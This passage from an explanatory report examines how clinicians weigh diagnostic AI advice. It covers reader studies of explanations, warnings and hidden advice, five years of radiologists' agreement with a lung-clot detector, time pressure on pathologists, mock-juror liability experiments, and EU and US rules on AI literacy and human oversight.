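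The 69 participants were 25 radiologists and 44 physicians from other specialties, such as emergency medicine. Each read 12 chest X-rays and chose from 14 diagnoses. They read three X-rays without AI, three with only the AI's diagnosis, three with the diagnosis and an optional map of the areas that influenced it, and three with the diagnosis and the examples. The researchers selected the X-rays so that the AI was right on two-thirds of them. The last column below combines the two accuracy figures in that proportion.

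| What the physicians saw | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| AI's diagnosis | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and examples | 69% | 27% | 55% |

Overall accuracy with the examples was about 55%, lower than the AI's 67%. Solomon and colleagues describe it as 70%, but that is the accuracy on X-rays the AI got right.

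The examples added 5 percentage points over the AI's diagnosis alone when the AI was right and nothing when it was wrong. The 5-point difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals run from 57% to 81% with the examples and from 51% to 76% without them.

Wrong advice did not seem to lower accuracy under any condition, but accuracy had little room to fall. Physicians without AI were right only 24% of the time on the X-rays that the AI got wrong. Each condition included about 69 readings in which the AI was wrong, and the physician would have been right unaided in only about 17 of them. Physicians' initial diagnoses were not recorded either, so it is unknown how often they adopted wrong advice.

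Solomon and colleagues think the examples are especially promising for physicians who are unsure. Among low-confidence answers, about 30% were right with the examples, compared with 15% with the diagnosis alone. But physicians rated their confidence after seeing the examples, so the examples may have changed which cases they were unsure about.

The examples also support only the AI's side of a disagreement. A physician who suspects a tumour when the AI reports fluid will see four pictures of fluid and none of a tumour. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes the same objection to cognitive forcing in general, because existing designs explain only the machine's decision. A fairer check would show confirmed examples of both diagnoses.

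### Pointing out or hiding doubtful advice

Software could also flag advice that needs a closer look. Researchers at Peking University Third Hospital tried this with 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals, who looked for ruptures of the anterior cruciate ligament, a common knee injury. Each clinician read the same 200 MRI scans with and without AI, in random order and two weeks apart. They also had each patient's history and examination findings. The screen showed how often the AI had been right on earlier scans with similar output, and the researchers warned clinicians not to rely on low-confidence diagnoses.

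The clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% without AI to 96.4% with it. In 8,000 pairs of readings, the AI corrected a wrong diagnosis 833 times and misled a clinician who had been right 132 times. If the unaided reading stands in for a first judgement, uptake of correct advice was about 97% and uptake of wrong advice was about 24%. These rates are approximate because clinicians can change their minds between two readings for other reasons. The published figures imply that the AI alone was right about 91% of the time, so clinicians using the AI did better than the clinicians or the AI did alone.

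Showing the AI's confidence did not stop its wrong advice from misleading clinicians. The AI misled them most when the screen gave its confidence as 25%, and on some of these scans they did worse with AI than without it. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that it had misled them.

The researchers therefore proposed hiding the AI's diagnosis whenever it was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. This would have affected 16 of the 200 scans. They only modelled the strategy by replacing each clinician's AI-assisted answers on those scans with the same clinician's unaided answers.

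| In 8,000 readings | All advice shown | Doubtful advice hidden (modelled) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician misled | 132 | 77 |
| Clinician corrected | 833 | 806 |
| Total errors | 290 | 265 |

Accuracy would have risen from 96.4% to 96.7%. Even this gain may be overestimated, since the researchers used the same readings to choose which advice to hide and to estimate the benefit. In practice, clinicians might also take missing advice as a sign that a scan is difficult, or trust the remaining advice more than they should.

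In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) used emergency-department records from two hospital systems to simulate clinicians working with an AI. A second program hid the AI's predictions when they were likely to be wrong or uncertain. When the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, the simulated clinicians made better decisions with the remaining predictions than they did alone. However, they followed fixed rules, such as never accepting a prediction that a patient was less ill than they had thought. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how hiding predictions would affect real clinicians' trust.

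*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of warnings on individual cases. The 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of them contained planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and the average rating from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

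This is the most encouraging result for any check on the advice, but the 7.6 points cover sound and flawed recommendations together, so it's unclear whether physicians rejected more wrong advice, accepted more correct advice, or both. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to spot. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar material may make the same mistake, which would turn the light green for wrong advice.

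### What the checks cost and where to aim them

The checks differ in how much work they leave to the clinician.

| Check | What the clinician has to do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Forced wait | Think about the case before seeing the advice | 30 seconds per case |
| Question about the AI's list | Judge whether the list is right | Not measured (three-minute limit with or without it) |
| Confirmed examples | Compare the new image with four others | Not measured |
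| Traffic light | Notice the warning and look harder | Not measured |
| Hidden advice | Read the case unaided | About 5 seconds more per hidden scan, from the knee readings |

A hospital could save time by requiring a check only when the clinician and the AI disagree. The invented clinician from earlier sections disagrees with her AI in 24 of every 100 cases. A 30-second wait adds 50 minutes per 100 cases if it applies to every case and 12 minutes if it applies only to disagreements. The same restriction would work for a question or a set of examples. But the software can identify a disagreement only if she has already recorded a diagnosis, so the hospital would also need commit-first reading.

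Such a check would also miss the eight of the AI's 15 errors that she makes too. A traffic light could catch some of these, because it flags doubtful advice whether or not the clinician agrees with it.

When a clinician and the AI disagree, any required check should apply whichever answer she chooses. If she has to justify accepting the AI's answer but can keep her own with one click, the extra work will probably lead her to rely on the AI too little.

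### Why a check needs evidence behind it

The AI is right in 17 of the 24 cases where it and the hypothetical clinician disagree. If she accepted its answer in all 24, she would be 85% accurate. If she can't see or look up anything that distinguishes those 17 cases from the other 7, no check can raise her accuracy above that.

Suppose instead that she can judge the AI's answer as well as Sakamoto's physicians judged its lists. She would approve 87% of correct advice and 64% of wrong advice. If she follows only the advice she approves, she starts from her unaided accuracy of 75%, gains 0.87 × 17 = 14.8 points and loses 0.64 × 7 = 4.5. She ends up at 85.3%, only 0.3 points better than if she had accepted everything.

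A check is better than accepting all advice only if the clinician rejects wrong advice more than 17 ÷ 7 = 2.4 times as often as correct advice. On the borrowed figures, she rejects it 36 ÷ 13 = 2.8 times as often, which is barely enough. A useful check becomes harder to design as the AI improves, because the required ratio rises. If the AI were right in 90% of disagreements, the ratio would have to exceed nine.

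The best evidence for checking the AI's advice is often information the AI did not have. The clinicians in the knee study could compare the scan with the patient's history and examination, which may partly explain why they outperformed an AI that read only the scan. Medical knowledge can help too. In an experiment described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, wrong AI advice with a convincing explanation lowered laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. This difference is also a reason to be cautious about applying the meal experiment's results to clinicians.

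An explanation from the AI helps only if the clinician can test it. JAMA's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that systematically biased AI made hospital clinicians less accurate, and that image-based explanations did not reduce this harm. A map of the image regions the AI used does not show whether its conclusion is right. Written reasoning may give the clinician more to check. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that radiologists relied on a language model more appropriately when it set out its reasoning step by step, but were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it gave a list of possible diagnoses.

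The evidence also has to be easy to use. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary of the paper's five experiments with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. This supports Sánchez's suggestion that clinicians fall back on general trust or distrust when advice is hard to check.

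Clinicians can overlook relevant evidence even when it is easy to get. The physicians studied by Vinas and colleagues kept trusting useless AI labels despite seeing every patient's outcome. A check that showed them the recovery rates of treated patients under each label, side by side, might have helped more than a general instruction to think again.

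## What happens in routine practice

Researchers tested all the interventions described so far on past or invented cases, where clinicians' answers did not affect anyone's care, so the experiments cannot show whether a course or a reading procedure changes how clinicians weigh AI advice in routine practice. Some of the most detailed evidence from routine practice concerns a program that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. This evidence shows how often radiologists agreed with the program over five years, but it does not test an intervention.

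### Radiologists and an AI that flags lung clots

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied a large US hospital system that introduced an AI program for detecting clots at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. When the program detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert with a preview of the suspicious area. The typical radiologist had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived, so the program gave a second opinion during the reading.

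The data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, and include several years before the radiologists had the AI program. The table compares their reports with the AI's output after they began using the program.

| Share of scans | Radiologist reported a clot | Radiologist reported no clot |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a clot | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| AI found no clot | 1.6% | 87.8% |

The average radiologist agreed with the AI in 97% of cases where it found no clot and 84% of cases where it flagged one. High agreement on negative results is expected even by chance, because radiologists diagnosed a clot in only about 10% of scans. Someone who reported clots at random at that rate would still agree with about 90% of the AI's negative results.

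Neither percentage measures reliance, because the radiologists did not record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They overruled its negative results in only 2–3% of cases throughout.

Radiologists also differed widely in how often they rejected flags. In the first year, a radiologist at the 95th percentile rejected about 65% of them. This fell to 30% by year two and rose to about 50% by year five, while the median fell from about 20% to zero. Some of this spread is probably chance, because a typical radiologist saw few flags. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, which at the average flag rate means about seven flags a year. Someone with a 12% chance of rejecting each flag would reject none of the seven in about 41% of years.

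Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same after the AI was introduced. This is weak evidence that radiologists used its advice well, because their final readings differed from the AI's on only 3.3% of scans. Even serious mistakes in those cases might not have noticeably changed the overall death rate.

### Learning or growing deference

The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists learned from patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right, or that they stopped examining the flags critically. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider both explanations and add that hospitals may have encouraged agreement to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits.

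A hypothetical example shows why the rejection rate cannot answer the question. Suppose 90 of every 100 flags are right and 10 are wrong.

| | Correct flags rejected | Wrong flags rejected | Wrong flags accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 22 | 8 | 2 | 24 |
| Second year, after learning | 3 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Second year, with more deference | 9 | 3 | 7 | 16 |

Under either explanation, the radiologists reject 30 flags in the first year and 12 in the second, and they make fewer errors in the second year because most flags are right. But if they have only become more deferential, the number of patients diagnosed with a clot they do not have rises from two to seven per 100 flags.

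To tell these explanations apart, a hospital would need the true diagnosis for a sample of accepted and rejected flags from each year. Experts could review those scans without seeing the AI's or the radiologist's findings. If radiologists had learned, they would reject a smaller share of the correct flags and at least as large a share of the wrong ones, whereas if they had become more deferential, they would reject a smaller share of both. A random sample of commit-first readings would also show whether the radiologists had changed how they used the advice or just become better at finding clots.

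A third possibility is that the flags changed. The AI flagged 10.7% of scans, so if the flags had stayed the same and radiologists had accepted another 18 in every 100, the share of scans with a diagnosed clot should have risen by about 1.9 percentage points. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues saw no discernible change in that share, although it ranged from 7% to 14% across months. A change in the mix of patients could have hidden the rise, or the AI might have raised fewer false alarms in the second year. The developer improved the interface during the study, but the AI's core functions stayed the same.

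Repeat scans provide limited evidence about whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Of 35,896 patients with an AI-assisted first scan, 1,375 had another within 30 days. Among the 26 rescanned patients whose radiologist had rejected an AI flag on the first scan, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot on the second scan in 65% of cases, and both found one in 31%. Even a larger sample would not settle who was right the first time, because a clot can form or dissolve between scans and doctors are more likely to rescan patients they are worried about.

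Records of how radiologists used the alerts are also hard to interpret. One group moved the cursor over the AI's preview image in about 26% of alerts and agreed with 91% of the AI's flags. Two other groups each agreed with 81%, though one moved the cursor over the image in only 8% of alerts and the other in 45%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the 8% group bypassed the AI and the 45% group vetted its evidence closely. If so, radiologists can reach the same agreement rate by ignoring the advice or by checking it, and telling whether the checking helped would require the true diagnoses.

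### Rare errors and late answers

Reader studies usually include far more disease and AI errors than routine practice does. In the hospital system, radiologists found a clot in about one in 56 scans that the AI had cleared. A radiologist has to search all 56 carefully to find it, even though the AI's answer will seem right on the other 55.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that people monitor automated systems poorly, especially very reliable ones. When an AI rarely errs, clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the few errors it makes. An experiment with many planted errors could understate this problem, because frequent errors remind participants to be careful.

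Rare disagreements also make it hard to learn from experience. At the average rate, a radiologist with a median workload in the hospital system would overrule the AI about twice a year, and one at the 95th percentile about 12 times. Even if they always found out who was right, most would need years to see the dozens of resolved disagreements it takes to learn how often the AI is right. But 96% of patients had no second scan within 30 days. Few radiologists can have learned much in a single year from the flags they rejected, though they may have learned from colleagues or from flags they doubted but accepted.

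### When the software or the clinician changes

A software update can make a clinician's training and the AI's track record obsolete. The invented clinician from earlier follows the AI on images from a new scanner and overrules it on images from an old one. She is right in 89% of cases, and the AI alone is right in 85%. An update might correct five errors per 100 cases on the old scanner, all of which she was already catching, and introduce three on the new scanner, in cases that both she and the AI used to get right.

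The AI's accuracy rises to 87%, but hers falls to 86%. She gains nothing from the corrections because she was already right in those cases, and she accepts all three of the AI's new errors. Telling her that the new version is more accurate would not warn her about these errors. She would need new results for each scanner, and the hospital may need months of cases to produce them.

Relying on automation for a long time can also make clinicians gradually worse at a task, which AHRQ describes as *deskilling*. For example, a radiologist who always reads with AI may lose the ability or confidence to read without it. AHRQ presents this as a concern and does not estimate how often it happens.

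A loss of skill would reduce what any intervention could achieve. In the original example, the clinician could reach 92% accuracy if she always judged correctly when to accept the AI's answer, because the AI is right in 85 of every 100 cases and she alone is right in another seven. If she could no longer diagnose five of those seven, her unaided accuracy would fall from 75% to 70%, and even perfect judgement would take her only to 87%. Her accuracy would stay at 85% if she accepted every AI answer, so a department that never had her read cases without the AI might not notice the loss until the AI failed or was unavailable.

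### Pathologists with ten seconds to decide

Clinicians in a busy department may have little time to question the AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first without help and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. In each round, they judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown.

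The AI was a working program, and about half of its estimates were seriously wrong. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for one kind of DNA test.

| With the AI's help | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned for the AI's wrong ones | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those answers | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
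| Average error in all answers | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Reliance on the AI (0 = ignored, 1 = fully adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Under time pressure, the experts moved closer to the AI's estimates but did not abandon right answers more often. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the resulting errors more severe, since these answers were further from the truth. This conclusion is uncertain, because each average comes from only 19 answers that varied widely, and an 8-point difference could easily arise by chance.

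Across both conditions, the AI's advice led experts to correct 29 wrong answers and abandon 38 right ones, yet their estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI than without it. These results are compatible because an estimate can improve a great deal without crossing the 25% cutoff, or cross it after a small change for the worse.

The 38 abandoned answers are about 7% of all 560 assessments, which Rosbach and colleagues call the automation bias rate. The rate at which experts followed wrong advice must be higher, because it is a share of fewer cases, but it cannot be calculated from the published figures. Some experts might also have changed their answers after two weeks even if they had received no advice.

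The countdown imperfectly imitates a busy clinic. Rosbach and colleagues point out that clinicians usually feel pressure from the number of cases waiting, not from a timer on each one. In the pulmonary embolism study, radiologists rejected 18.5% of flags on day shifts and 15.4% on night shifts, but the difference was not statistically significant. Night work is only a rough measure of time pressure, so this comparison neither confirms nor contradicts the experiment.

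### How jurors judge a radiologist who overrules AI

Fear of a lawsuit can also affect how clinicians use advice. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two hypothetical malpractice cases. In one case a radiologist missed a brain bleed, and in the other a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the AI.

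Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives most of the results for the brain case. The exact figure for the last row is from Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026).

| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
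| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | 72.9% |

In the lung case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Participants judged a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI less harshly if they knew the AI's error rate. Bernstein suggests that people otherwise tend to assume AI is always right. Telling jurors the error rate may therefore help them judge a disagreement more fairly, though there is little evidence that the same information helps clinicians decide when to disagree.

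Bettelheim's November 2026 article drew new attention to the legal risk of disagreeing with AI. Its main evidence is this experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, rather than a court ruling. Bettelheim notes that courts have set few precedents on how AI affects malpractice liability in fields like radiology. The experiment's participants read short descriptions and answered individually, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together.

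A second experiment by the group tested whether reading order matters to jurors. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who rejected a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. Some learned that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's output, and others that the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. In the first group, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% in the second.

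The radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same harm in both versions. Jurors may have been more lenient because the radiologist had looked twice or because the first reading was independent, and the experiment does not show which. Either way, commit-first reading could protect a radiologist in court without making her diagnoses more accurate. A hospital might then adopt it for legal reasons even if its AI is so accurate that the procedure causes more misdiagnoses than it prevents.

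In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says that reading twice will take longer, and that each practice has to weigh the added time against the legal benefit. Whether it does take longer is uncertain, since the veterinary radiologists studied by Fogliato and colleagues took no more time when they committed to a reading before seeing the AI's output.

These results complicate the earlier argument that legal risk mainly pushes clinicians towards their own judgement. A radiologist who expects jurors to punish her for overruling a correct flag has a reason to accept more flags, or at least to order another test. She would then reject fewer correct flags but accept more false ones. Bernstein warns that such *defensive medicine*, in which doctors order extra scans to protect themselves, costs money and makes patients anxious. The experiments did not test whether radiologists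 behave this way, or how jurors would judge a radiologist who harmed a patient by accepting a false alarm.

In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. According to Bettelheim, the association also wants developers to disclose their products' limitations and performance. Depending on its wording, such a law might protect a doctor who follows wrong AI advice but not one who rejects correct advice, which would make following the AI the safer legal choice.

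### What European law and US guidance ask for

The European Union's AI Act originally required organisations that supply or use AI to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty from 27 July 2026. Hospitals and other organisations must now take measures to help their staff develop AI literacy, taking into account the staff's training and the patients concerned, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. According to the regulation's preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and was a burden on smaller ones.

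A hospital could probably meet this duty by running a course, without measuring whether its clinicians then use AI advice better. In guidance on the earlier wording, the European Commission said that asking staff to read a system's instructions might be ineffective and insufficient in many cases. This is sensible, but there is little evidence that a full course makes clinicians better at telling good advice from bad.

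Article 14 of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires suppliers to provide high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them understand their capacities and limitations. Suppliers must also enable those people to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article does not mention the opposite tendency to reject correct advice, so a supplier could comply by adding a warning that makes clinicians more cautious about everything the AI recommends.

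These duties do not yet apply to diagnostic AI. For high-risk systems covered by EU product-safety laws, including those on medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Two provisions may narrow them further:

- The Commission can limit specific duties where the product laws already provide equivalent protection, and must decide on the details by 2 August 2027.
- Systems already in use before the start date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

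Most hospital staff may not know about these rules. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*, a 2026 survey of 109 clinicians, managers, lawyers and IT staff at one Romanian centre, found that 24.8% were familiar with the AI Act and 67.9% with the EU's data-protection law.

In its guidance, the US FDA relies on professionals to review the AI's suggestions. AHRQ questions whether this is enough, because people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently. It adds that clinicians under time pressure may check less carefully to gain the time the AI was supposed to save them. AHRQ calls for attention to how clinicians interact with AI, but does not recommend a particular training course, reading order or check.
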